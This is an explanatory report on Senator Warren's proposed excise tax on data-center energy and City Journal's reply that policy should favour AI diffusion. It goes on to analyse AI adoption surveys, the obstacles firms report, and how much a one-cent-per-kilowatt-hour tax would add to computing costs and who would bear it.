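# City Journal's Reply to Elizabeth Warren's Proposal to Tax AI

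## What did Warren propose, and what did City Journal answer?

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in *Warren for TIME* (2026), an op-ed that Time magazine ran on May 27, that the United States should tax artificial intelligence (AI), starting with the energy its data centers use, and spend the money on the American people. City Journal replied two days later in *Elizabeth Warren’s AI Tax Mistake* (2026) that policy should encourage AI's diffusion and should not tax the infrastructure that makes it useful. Diffusion here means AI's spread into everyday use by firms, workers, households and public bodies.

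### Background

A data center is a building full of computers that train AI models, run them for users or do other computing. The economics paper *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* describes data centers as the physical infrastructure behind cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet), AI and enterprise software. One building can do all of this work at once, so a tax on data centers also falls on computing unrelated to AI unless the law separates the uses. The computers and their cooling equipment run day and night, which makes electricity use a convenient but rough measure of how much computing a site does.

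An excise tax is a tax on a particular good or activity, usually a fixed amount per unit, such as the federal gasoline tax of 18.4 cents per gallon. A business owes it whether or not it makes a profit. Ramzanali pointed out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalog of options from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. An electricity tax would still raise revenue from their computing, although the bill would go first to the data center's operator.

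A bill that Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced in August gives an idea of how such a tax would work. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. (A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.) The tax would apply to sites with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a site drawing a steady 10 megawatts all year would owe about $876,000, and one drawing 100 megawatts would owe about $8.8 million.

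Warren is a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, as Bloomberg Tax noted in *Elizabeth Warren Demands AI Legislation Include Tax* (2026). The committee handles tax legislation, so a federal tax on data centers would normally pass through it. She is also the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Banking Committee. In that role, she pressed for a hearing in June with senior officials on the Trump administration's AI policy, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Morning Tech* (2026). Because Democrats are in the minority, she can draft a tax and campaign for it, but Republicans decide what both committees take up.

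City Journal is a magazine of policy and cultural commentary published by the Manhattan Institute for Policy Research, a nonprofit that calls itself "a leading free-market think tank." Meigs, a senior fellow at the institute and a contributing editor of City Journal, had already argued against local and state restrictions on data centers in *Don’t Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom*. In a newsletter, the institute described its work as documenting "real benefits of data center construction" while acknowledging the industry's political difficulties.

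### Warren's case

Warren began with inequality, describing an economy that already sends wealth to the very rich. She quoted unnamed technology executives who fear "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and a "permanent underclass." AI is creating dozens of billionaires, she wrote, while companies lay off workers "in the name of AI." She worded this carefully, giving only the companies' stated reason, and an employer may have motives for blaming AI for layoffs that have another cause.

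Warren's evidence on jobs came mostly from forecasts. She cited the prediction by heads of large technology companies that AI will soon automate most white-collar tasks, and conceded that some of this "may be hyperbole." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already said in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Much of Warren's argument holds even if he is right, because her case for new spending was conditional. If millions of people lose their jobs, she argued, the government will need money to support them. She added that Americans often get health insurance through an employer, so a family can lose its health coverage along with its income after a layoff.

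Two further complaints concern people who keep their jobs. Warren blamed data centers for higher utility bills, citing an increase of as much as 267 percent over five years for families living near large ones. She also cited experts who warn that enthusiasm for AI is inflating a financial bubble that could end in another crash. This warning is in some tension with her proposal, because a crash would shrink the fortunes and share prices she wants to tax, and revenue would fall just as workers needed help. Revenue from a tax on electricity would fall less, provided the data centers kept running.

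Besides taxes, Warren called for regulation against harms such as cyberattacks, protection for households from AI's demand for energy, and closer scrutiny of private credit, the lending by investment funds that finances many AI projects. She did not explain how the government would hold down utility bills. Her data-center tax would not do so by itself, because it would raise money for the Treasury without changing the rates utilities charge households. She mentioned moratoriums on data centers as a sign of public anger but did not endorse them.

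The first of Warren's three sets of tax measures would change how businesses are taxed. She wrote that companies pay payroll taxes on their workers' wages but get tax breaks when they invest in technology. She described this as effectively "a tax penalty for hiring human beings" and a reward for buying machines, which she believes encourages companies to replace people with AI. She proposed raising taxes on corporations and on capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) and closing corporate loopholes. She would also strengthen the corporate minimum tax, which Congress created in 2022 for companies reporting more than $1 billion in yearly profit.

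Warren also called for a wealth tax, a yearly tax on what a person owns minus debts. An employee owes income tax on each paycheck, but a founder whose shares rise in value owes none on the increase until he sells. Warren argued that "AI billionaires" get rich this way and that some of the wealthiest Americans pay lower tax rates than a teacher in Boston. She had reintroduced a wealth tax bill in March, with a rate of 2 percent a year on people worth more than $50 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026).

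Only the last measure singles out AI. The higher corporate taxes would also apply to an oil company, and the wealth tax to an heir to a supermarket fortune. Warren proposed "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" to reach AI companies "directly." She wrote that trillion-dollar companies control or operate most AI data centers, so the tax could fall on those able to afford it, and "the bigger the data center, the more they pay." She presented this as a beginning and urged readers to consider "bigger and bolder" ideas that sound radical now.

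Warren anticipated the objection that the United States would fall behind its rivals, but answered it only with an assurance that the country would continue "to stay competitive in the AI race." Whether it would depends on the size of the tax, which the word "reasonable" doesn't specify.

The money would go to universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee (a public promise of work to everyone who wants it) and more generous unemployment insurance. A tax on electricity could cover little of this. Salinas projects that her 1-cent tax would raise $1.76 billion a year from the whole industry. Meta alone paid $2.8 billion in federal income tax in 2025, even though its bill had fallen sharply that year. Unless Warren has a far higher rate in mind, most of the revenue would have to come from the wealth tax and the business taxes, and the data-center tax that made the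 op-ed newsworthy is probably a minor part of the financing.

Warren closed by arguing that the American people "deserve to share in the success of this technology" because developers trained AI on human creativity and intelligence, federal investment in science paid for part of the research, and the data centers stand on American land and draw on a shared electric grid. She makes the same appeal in a short video from her office, *It's time to tax AI and invest in people*.

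Ramzanali also describes today's AI as resting on decades of government spending, which supports the point about research. He judges that AI has "almost certainly" cost the government far more than it has contributed, counting tax breaks. The point about land and the grid is weaker on its own. A company that buys its land and pays the full cost of its power has already compensated the public for both, so the argument works only if data centers pay less than they cost. A tax would also send money to the Treasury, not to the writers and artists whose work developers used as training material. The argument can justify a public share in AI's profits, but it gives no particular reason to collect that share by taxing electricity.

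### What Warren left open

Warren did not give a rate for the data-center tax, a size threshold or a revenue estimate, and she attached no bill text. She also left out several choices that would determine who pays.

Warren's phrase "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" is ambiguous. A flat charge per kilowatt-hour would fit, since at Salinas's rate a site ten times larger owes ten times as much. But Warren may have meant a graduated tax, in which larger sites pay more for each kilowatt-hour. That would penalize size itself and could lead a company to build several medium-sized sites instead of one large one.

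Her two aims for the tax can also conflict. A tax on "the companies that can afford it" would depend on a measure of the company, such as its profit or market value. But a tax that rises with the size of the data center could charge a young, heavily indebted firm with a huge site more than a trillion-dollar company with a small one. Warren did not say which aim would take priority.

It is also unclear what counts as an AI data center, because the same computers can train a model one week and store a hospital's records the next. "Energy" includes more than electricity from the grid. Some operators burn gas in their own generators, and a tax limited to utility bills would give others a reason to do the same.

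Warren appears to have settled none of this in the months since. At the end of September, she led letters, co-signed by Senators Tina Smith and Jeff Merkley, to the chief executives of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The senators asked how much each company had deducted for AI and data centers under the Republican tax law of 2025, and how it had lobbied before the law passed. Almazora (2026) covered the letters in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* and cited only the May op-ed for Warren's own plan to tax data centers.

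The letters supported one of her earlier complaints with figures. The 2025 law made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the whole cost of qualifying equipment in the year they start using it, instead of spreading the deduction over many years. Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025 on roughly the same profit, Almazora reported, while its capital spending reached $72 billion, most of it for data centers and other AI projects. The senators reasoned that much of that spending may have been deductible at once, but they could not tell how much, so they asked.

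Other Democrats have filled in the details of their own plans. One is Salinas's bill. Another comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, who proposed in August to tax data-center operators on their gross receipts and added in October the package in the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Their rates and estimates don't apply to Warren's tax, so anyone who criticizes it as too high or praises the revenue it would raise is guessing.

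### City Journal's reply

City Journal answered during a wider fight over data centers. Meigs cited the analyst Robert Bryce's count of more than 70 communities that had moved to restrict or reject projects in the first four months of 2026. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month ban on construction, but the governor vetoed it. The magazine had taken up the subject on May 5 in *What the Data Center Debate Gets Wrong* (2026), whose subtitle describes the backlash as increasingly "disconnected from the policies that actually govern its impacts." A more general piece, *America Has Reached a Turning Point for AI Policy* (2026), followed on May 14.

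A week later, City Journal published *AI Policy Should Focus on Diffusion, Not Redistribution*. The article criticized the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, a new group of Democratic strategists, former officials and technologists, arguing that a "distribution-first approach" could slow the growth the center hopes to share. Redistribution means moving income or wealth between people through taxes, cash payments and public services. The article came out six days before Warren's op-ed, so it cannot be a reply to her, but she supports two of the center's preliminary ideas, a larger safety net and higher taxes on capital.

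Only the headline and subtitle of the May 29 reply are available, without a byline. The headline calls Warren's AI tax a mistake. The reason given in the subtitle is that the country should encourage AI's diffusion and "not tax the infrastructure needed to make it useful."

The first part of the subtitle is a claim about priorities. Warren asked how the public could share in AI's gains, while City Journal wants policy to concentrate on getting AI into use. A government could do both by promoting the technology and taxing the resulting profits. The two aims conflict only if the tax hinders the technology, and the second part of the subtitle implies that Warren's tax would.

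The reasoning behind that implication is presumably that taxing the power data centers use would make computing more expensive. Operators would then build less or charge more, and some firms and households that would have adopted AI would do without it. Each step is plausible, but the subtitle doesn't indicate how large the effect would be. The tax could deter almost nobody or many people, depending on the rate. Since Warren named no rate, neither side has shown that the tax would be harmless or harmful.

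City Journal's objection, which concerned how widely Americans use AI, differs from one that Republicans in Congress have made. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that if the country starts to tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." He was worried that companies might develop AI abroad, above all in China. A tax could have that effect without reducing use in the United States, because Americans can still use models trained abroad. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, made a different argument, that the tax code "doesn’t need an apocalypse clause."

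City Journal's objection to taxing infrastructure applies mainly to the excise tax, not to the rest of Warren's program. A reader could agree with the magazine about data centers and still favor a wealth tax or more public spending on health care. In its May 21 article, City Journal warned more broadly against any tax that lowers the return on investment, which would include Warren's business taxes. In the table, "unanswered" means not answered in the headline or subtitle of the May 29 reply, and the last column gives the nearest point from the May 21 article.

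| Warren's claim | City Journal, May 29 | City Journal, May 21 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could concentrate wealth | Unanswered | Distribution matters, but only after AI has spread |
| AI threatens jobs, and the tax code rewards replacing workers | Unanswered | Help people adapt to disruption |
| Data centers raise household utility bills | Unanswered | No direct answer; make energy projects easier to build |
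| Enthusiasm for AI may be feeding a financial bubble | Unanswered | No answer |
| The government should tax the energy data centers use | Answered: do not tax the infrastructure AI needs | Energy and data centers are likely limits on AI's spread |
| Corporate and capital gains taxes should rise | Unanswered | Taxes that reduce returns on investment slow adoption |
| The country needs a wealth tax | Unanswered | No specific answer; general criticism of higher taxes on capital |
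| Revenue should pay for health care, education and jobs | Unanswered | Growth must come before redistribution |
| The public helped to build AI and deserves a share | Unanswered | No answer |

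## Why does City Journal put diffusion before redistribution?

City Journal gave its reasons in two other articles. Most of the argument is in its May 21 criticism of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, and a longer essay later in the year named the position "diffusionism." Jesse Arm and Sean Speer, who are on the Manhattan Institute's staff, appear to have written the essay, since they adapted it for the New York Post as *How to Build a Pro-AI Majority*.

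### The argument

Put together, the two articles make a case in four steps.

1. AI makes a country richer through wide use. On May 21, City Journal described the "first-order task" as getting AI into enough firms, public institutions and workers' hands to produce gains at all. Arm and Speer agree that the economic gains depend on diffusion.
2. Supply is what mainly holds that use back. The May 21 article names energy, data centers and capital investment as the likely constraints. In City Journal, Arm and Speer added transmission lines, land-use rules, permits and water.
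3. Taxes that lower the return on investment slow adoption. This comes from the May 21 article, which makes the same complaint about regulation and labor-market rules. Arm and Speer list "punitive taxes" beside moratoriums and permit refusals as measures that could throttle AI's deployment.
4. Growth therefore has to come before distribution. Arm and Speer wrote that a society "cannot redistribute prosperity it has failed to generate." In the May 21 article, distribution becomes a pressing question only after policy has maximized the gains.

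The case against Warren's data-center tax depends most on the claim that a shortage of computing keeps firms from using AI. If that is true, a tax on computing makes the shortage worse. But if firms hold back because they see no use for AI or have nobody who can install it, the tax would raise costs without affecting the main obstacle.

The magazine also tends to treat taxes and bans alike. In April, City Journal traced the demand for both to a belief that the technology industry takes much more than it gives. But a tax, unlike a ban, lets the operator decide whether a building is still worth having.

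In City Journal, Arm and Speer present diffusionism as both a growth policy and a kind of distribution. Its aim, they wrote, is to "place AI's capabilities in as many hands as possible." A shop owner who can build software without hiring programmers gains something a cash payment would not give him. To support this view, they cite studies in which the least experienced workers gained the most from AI.

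Much of Arm and Speer's essay is about votes. An Echelon Insights poll sorts Americans into seven groups, and they count two of these, together 30 percent of the electorate, as natural supporters of AI. They think center-left voters who like new technology could add 12 percent. They consider another 18 percent, who are young and skeptical, open to persuasion, and enough of these voters would give the coalition a majority.

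Many people outside the magazine also put diffusion first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition with China as a marathon of diffusion, while others see a sprint to build the first artificial general intelligence. During the Biden administration, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center and a co-author called diffusion the real bottleneck in an article excerpted in ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*. They stressed education, clear regulation and more flexible public institutions. So a person can agree with City Journal that diffusion should come first and still doubt that more data centers are what the country needs.

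### The China shock and the 7 percent forecast

City Journal supports its warning by comparing AI to trade with China. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that competition from Chinese imports did lasting damage to some American workers and communities, an episode known as the China shock. City Journal accepts this finding but argues that too many policymakers concluded from it that trade was a bad idea, when the right lesson was that people need better help adapting to economic change. It says policymakers may now make the same mistake about AI.

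The episode also counts against the magazine's ordering. In their 2013 paper *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to Chinese imports. Disability, unemployment and other benefit payments rose in the most exposed places, but replaced only a small part of the income that people there lost. The federal government had run a program for workers displaced by trade since the 1960s, but it stayed small. So the United States took the growth first and put off most of the compensation, much of which never came. City Journal could answer that it wants better help for workers this time, but the May 21 article proposes no program.

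City Journal also supports its case with a Goldman Sachs forecast that wide adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) could raise world GDP by roughly 7 percent over ten years. Goldman published the forecast in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so it was three years old when City Journal cited it.

Several newer figures are lower. *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao 2026) cites a projection that generative AI will add 1.5 percent to American GDP by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. At that pace, the gain would be a little under 3 percent in a decade. The survey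 covers only existing firms, so it leaves out any that AI has yet to create.

Estimates of AI's economic gains vary too widely to put much weight on any single number. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote in Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that they range from a few percent of GDP over a decade to considerably more if AI speeds up innovation.

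City Journal concedes that 7 percent may prove optimistic but argues that even a modest rise in productivity growth would matter for living standards. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that a tax delayed AI's spread by six months and that the gains would otherwise build up evenly over ten years. American output would then be about 0.35 percent lower than without the delay if Goldman's figure held for the United States, and a little under 0.1 percent lower on the projection that Chao cites. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, even the smaller loss exceeds $20 billion a year, many times the $1.76 billion that Salinas expects from her 1-cent tax. City Journal would easily win the argument if a data-center tax caused a delay that long, but the forecasts don't estimate how long a tax would delay AI.

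### How far has AI spread?

Estimates of how widely AI has spread depend on what they count. The Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the period ending May 3, 19.8 percent had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was about 14 percent in retail and almost 40 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. By early October the national rate had reached 24.6 percent, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

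Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. He also noted that the bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier, much lower ones.

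A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the 18 percent of firms that used AI last winter accounted for 32 percent of employment. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys of firms with a survey of individuals, in which an even higher share used generative AI.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains why two other popular figures are higher still. The consulting firm McKinsey asks people in 97 countries about their own organizations, and more than a third of them work at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, counts the customers that pay for an AI product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to state that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September,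 although Ramp's customers are not a representative sample. For Europe, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) drew on a survey of about 6,000 firms and counted even experimental use.

| Who or what counts as a user | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
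| People in the American labor force who use generative AI | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Euro area firms with any AI use | December 2025 | About 70% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organization regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Much of this use is shallow. Only 7 percent of the euro area firms called their use significant. In the Census working paper, 57 percent of American firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some effect on operating profit.

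These results fit City Journal's premise that the large gains from AI are still to come and depend on more use. They also suggest that the number of users is a poor measure of progress. A firm that pays for a chatbot and changes nothing else counts in diffusion statistics but may add very little to growth.

### What holds firms back?

Evidence supports City Journal's argument about supply. Large AI companies committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chips, power and specialized labor, according to Liberty Street Economics. Memory chips have become much more expensive, and Lenzu points to signs that AI is also pushing up energy prices. Late in 2025 the companies' capital spending exceeded the cash they earned from operations, and they raised more than $100 billion in new debt. We would expect rising prices and heavy borrowing when demand for computing exceeds supply, and a tax would increase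 the cost of expanding that supply.

But a shortage at the companies that build data centers does not explain why a dentist or a roofing contractor has no use for AI. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports Census answers from businesses with no plans to adopt AI in the next six months. About 63 percent said it did not apply to their work. About 22 percent lacked knowledge of AI, and the same share worried about privacy or security. Only 7 percent mentioned cost, and only 6 percent mentioned a shortage of skilled workers. The state's figures are close to the national ones.

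European firms put more weight on skills. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 percent of euro area firms without AI saw no use for it, while around 20 percent cited incompatible systems and a similar share cited a lack of skills. Large firms were less likely to say AI was useless and more likely to say it was hard to install. This may partly explain the contrast with North Carolina, since a business with no plans for AI has had no reason to find out that it lacks the staff. Trust is also a problem among households. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 35 percent of households used AI to find information in June 2025, while 14 percent of people trusted the information it provided.

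Cost sometimes ranks higher among the barriers to adopting AI. OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports that firms in many earlier studies named cost as a barrier and asked for more public money. But the cost of adopting AI includes training, consultants and new software, and an electricity tax would affect only the cost of computing.

Surveys that ask firms why they don't use AI have a weakness, because a manager who says that AI "does not apply" may not know what it can do. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests such ignorance matters. Euro area firms underestimated the share of comparable competitors investing in AI by about 18 percentage points on average. Researchers then told some of the firms, chosen at random, how much their competitors had invested. Those firms raised the share of their own investment that they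 planned to spend on AI by nearly two percentage points, a substantial change when the average was 9 percent. The firms may not follow through on these plans, but the information changed them without any new computing capacity.

If a shortage of computing were keeping willing firms from using AI, fewer firms would be using it than had planned to. A July working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, covered by TechInformed, shows no such gap. Just over 20 percent of American businesses expected in late 2025 to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent used it in the second quarter of 2026. This is an imperfect test of the claim about supply, since firms may have allowed for high prices when they made their plans.

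The usual precedent for slow diffusion is the electric factory, and its history offers some support to both sides. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share didn't pass half until around 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in a lighter, single-story building. That required a new factory, so owners with a serviceable old one had good reason to wait. But David also considered the price of electricity important. It fell in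 real terms during the 1910s, shortly before productivity surged.

Many firms that use AI today resemble the factory with one new motor. Most AI-using businesses in North Carolina had made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. For firms that do reorganize, economists describe a "productivity J-curve," in which measured productivity dips while a firm spends money on new processes and data and rises only once they work. A data center does not supply the education, computing skills or earlier digitalization within a firm that *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, identifies as critical to adoption.

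City Journal is probably wrong, then, about what keeps the typical firm from adopting AI. It may be right about the heaviest users, because a software agent that works for hours needs far more computing than an employee who asks a chatbot a question, and growth may come mostly from deeper use. The surveys also reflect today's prices, and cost may rank low as an obstacle because companies have built so many data centers and developers such as OpenAI are still running at a loss. If building stopped, cost would presumably rank higher. This is a good argument against blocking data centers, but its strength against a tax depends on how large the tax is.

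### Must distribution wait?

City Journal's ordering is hard to dispute insofar as a government cannot tax income that nobody has earned. But Congress doesn't have to wait to pass a tax on AI profits, since such a tax would raise little while profits are small and more as they grow. Warren's tax on electricity does not depend on profit, so the magazine's worry about timing has some merit there.

City Journal can reply that investors look ahead, so even a tax due in 2032 might discourage a project planned for next year. A distant tax does discourage investment less than an immediate one, so delay would allow some more investment. But the same reasoning is a problem for anyone who promises to redistribute later, because the promise discourages investment now unless investors doubt it, in which case workers have little reason to believe it either.

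The magazine also did not say how to tell when diffusion had gone far enough. Electric motors took about four decades to supply half of factory power. The Census Bureau finds that a quarter of American firms use AI, while McKinsey finds that nearly nine in ten organizations do. A politician who wanted to put off the question of distribution could cite the lower figure for years.

Waiting might also change who has the power to decide. In *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, a founder of the center that City Journal criticized warned of "extreme power and wealth concentration" and asked how governments that rely on income and payroll taxes would then fund themselves. If AI moves income from wages to capital, owners of capital would have more money to spend on politics, workers would have less bargaining power, and the Treasury would lose revenue just as demands on it grew. Congress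 might by then be unable to create a tax or public fund that it could create today. The AI industry is already active in elections. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described a campaign by an AI super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

This argument is plausible but speculative. One super PAC is not enough evidence that an industry can block taxes, and Arm and Speer see the opposite danger, a technology so unpopular that "no amount of lobbying" will rescue it. Creating institutions early does not make them safe, either. A reader who commented on the center's announcement pointed out that elites can easily cut benefits, and preferred "distributing intelligence itself, not the profits from it." This is close to diffusionism, but most people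 would rent their AI from a developer, which can raise the price or withdraw the service much as a legislature can cut a benefit.

Other proposals would address distribution before the growth arrives. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* proposes "predistribution," which would give people reliable electricity, internet access, devices, AI tools and the skills to use them well before advanced AI arrives, so that they could earn from it instead of living on transfers. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) starts earlier, when companies choose what to build, and offers a way to judge whether a type of AI will create more demand for labor than it displaces. Both plans treat sharing the gains as part of how a technology develops, rather than as a separate stage that comes later.

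Arm and Speer's own account of politics supports the same conclusion. In City Journal they reported that about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and warned that a hostile public could stop the construction they think diffusion depends on. They advise winning communities over with "tangible local benefit." To persuade people to accept a data center, that benefit must be offered before the center is built, and it is a form of distribution even if its advocates don't call it that. Mittelsteadt and his co-author likewise wanted governments to limit the harm from AI so that a backlash would not slow its spread.

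Public spending can also speed up diffusion when it pays for what firms lack. Warren wants to fund education and apprenticeships, which City Journal would group with redistribution. If managers don't know what AI can do and can't find people to install it, some of that money would help firms adopt it, provided the courses taught the skills employers are missing.

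## How much would a tax on data-center electricity cost, and who would pay it?

The seriousness of City Journal's warning about taxing infrastructure depends on how much the tax would raise computing costs. Warren named no rate, so this section uses the one cent per kilowatt-hour in Salinas's bill as an illustration.

### What one cent would add

A data center that drew one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) around the clock would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost its operator $87.6 million. Few sites draw their maximum power all the time. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, modeled a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, assuming that the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to that. Such a site would use about 7.1 billion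 kilowatt-hours a year. Its operator would pay about $590 million for the electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and owe $71 million in tax.

That is 12 percent on top of the power bill, but power is a small part of what computing costs. Epoch AI puts the full cost of the site at $8.5 billion a year, which spreads the price of the servers and buildings over their working lives and includes a return on the money invested. Servers account for about 60 percent of this and energy for about 7 percent, according to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm. The tax would therefore raise the cost of compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model, by about 0.8 percent. The general rule is:

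*rise in the cost of compute = electricity's share of cost × (tax per kilowatt-hour ÷ price per kilowatt-hour)*

If electricity made up 10 percent of a site's costs and power cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-cent tax would make compute 1.25 percent more expensive. A ten-cent tax would make compute 12.5 percent more expensive at that site and about 8 percent more expensive at the one in Epoch AI's model, because it would more than double the price of power at both.

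Other estimates give electricity a larger share of costs, but the result changes little. Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newest chips to spend $1.3 billion a year on power and lose six times as much to hardware depreciation, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Power is about 14 percent of those two costs combined, twice its share in Epoch AI's model. But Foxconn's figure also implies a price of almost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load, so a one-cent tax would raise the power bill by a smaller percentage and the combined costs by just under 1 percent.

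The lifespan of the chips is a more important uncertainty. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. The one-cent tax would add about 0.5 percent to that annual cost in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

TheCUBE Research calls comparing electricity with the price of chips a trap, because an operator that has already bought its chips only has to pay to run them. The firm cites an estimate that electricity makes up roughly 30 percent of a facility's cash operating costs, and well over half at a site that runs near capacity. The objection is fair for decisions about whether to keep old chips running, and a tax would lead operators to retire inefficient ones sooner. But a company deciding whether to build a new data center still has to count the price of the chips, and City Journal's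 argument is mainly about building.

### Who would bear it?

Tax incidence means who ends up poorer because of a tax, which may not be whoever sends in the payment. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* points out that a tax on computing would make computing more expensive whether Congress charged it to data-center operators or to AI users. An operator that owed the tax would try to charge its customers more, while customers who owed it would look for a lower price from the operator.

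How the two sides divide the cost depends on which of them can more easily walk away. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. For a small tax in a competitive market:

*share passed on to buyers = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)*

Suppose buyers cut their use by 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. An operator with a finished data center can't do much except run it, so its elasticity of supply might be 0.2. Buyers would then bear about a sixth of the tax and the operator the rest. Over several years, companies can choose whether to build at all, so supply responds more to price. With an elasticity of supply of 4, buyers would bear 80 percent. These supply figures are only illustrations, but the direction of the change is reliable. Owners of existing data centers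 bear most of a new tax at first, and buyers bear more of it over time.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied use and prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. They estimated a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one for a particular model from a particular provider. Some of that response comes from customers who switch to another company offering the same model. A national tax would raise costs at every American provider, leaving fewer cheap alternatives, so demand for AI as a whole is probably less elastic in the short run.

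Chip makers could also bear part of the tax. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, limits the market for AI processors. While chips are scarce, their makers earn economic rent, meaning profit above what was needed to make the investment worthwhile. A tax on electricity makes each chip slightly less valuable to its buyer, so the seller may have to accept a lower price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power requires about $30 billion of computing hardware. Five years of the one-cent tax would come to about $355 million, so a discount of little more than 1 percent on the hardware would cover it.

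If a shortage of chips limits AI, a small tax would reduce suppliers' profits before it reduced the amount of computing, which complicates City Journal's case. The tax would worsen the shortage only to the extent that lower profits discouraged companies from expanding supply.

### From the meter to the chatbot

The operator would receive the tax bill, but it often runs the building for someone else. Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes contracts in which a large technology company commits, before construction begins, to lease all of a data center's servers and storage for many years. Until such a contract expires, its terms determine whether the landlord or the tenant pays a new tax. Google trains and runs its Gemini models in its own data centers, so it could pass the tax on only through the price of the finished service.

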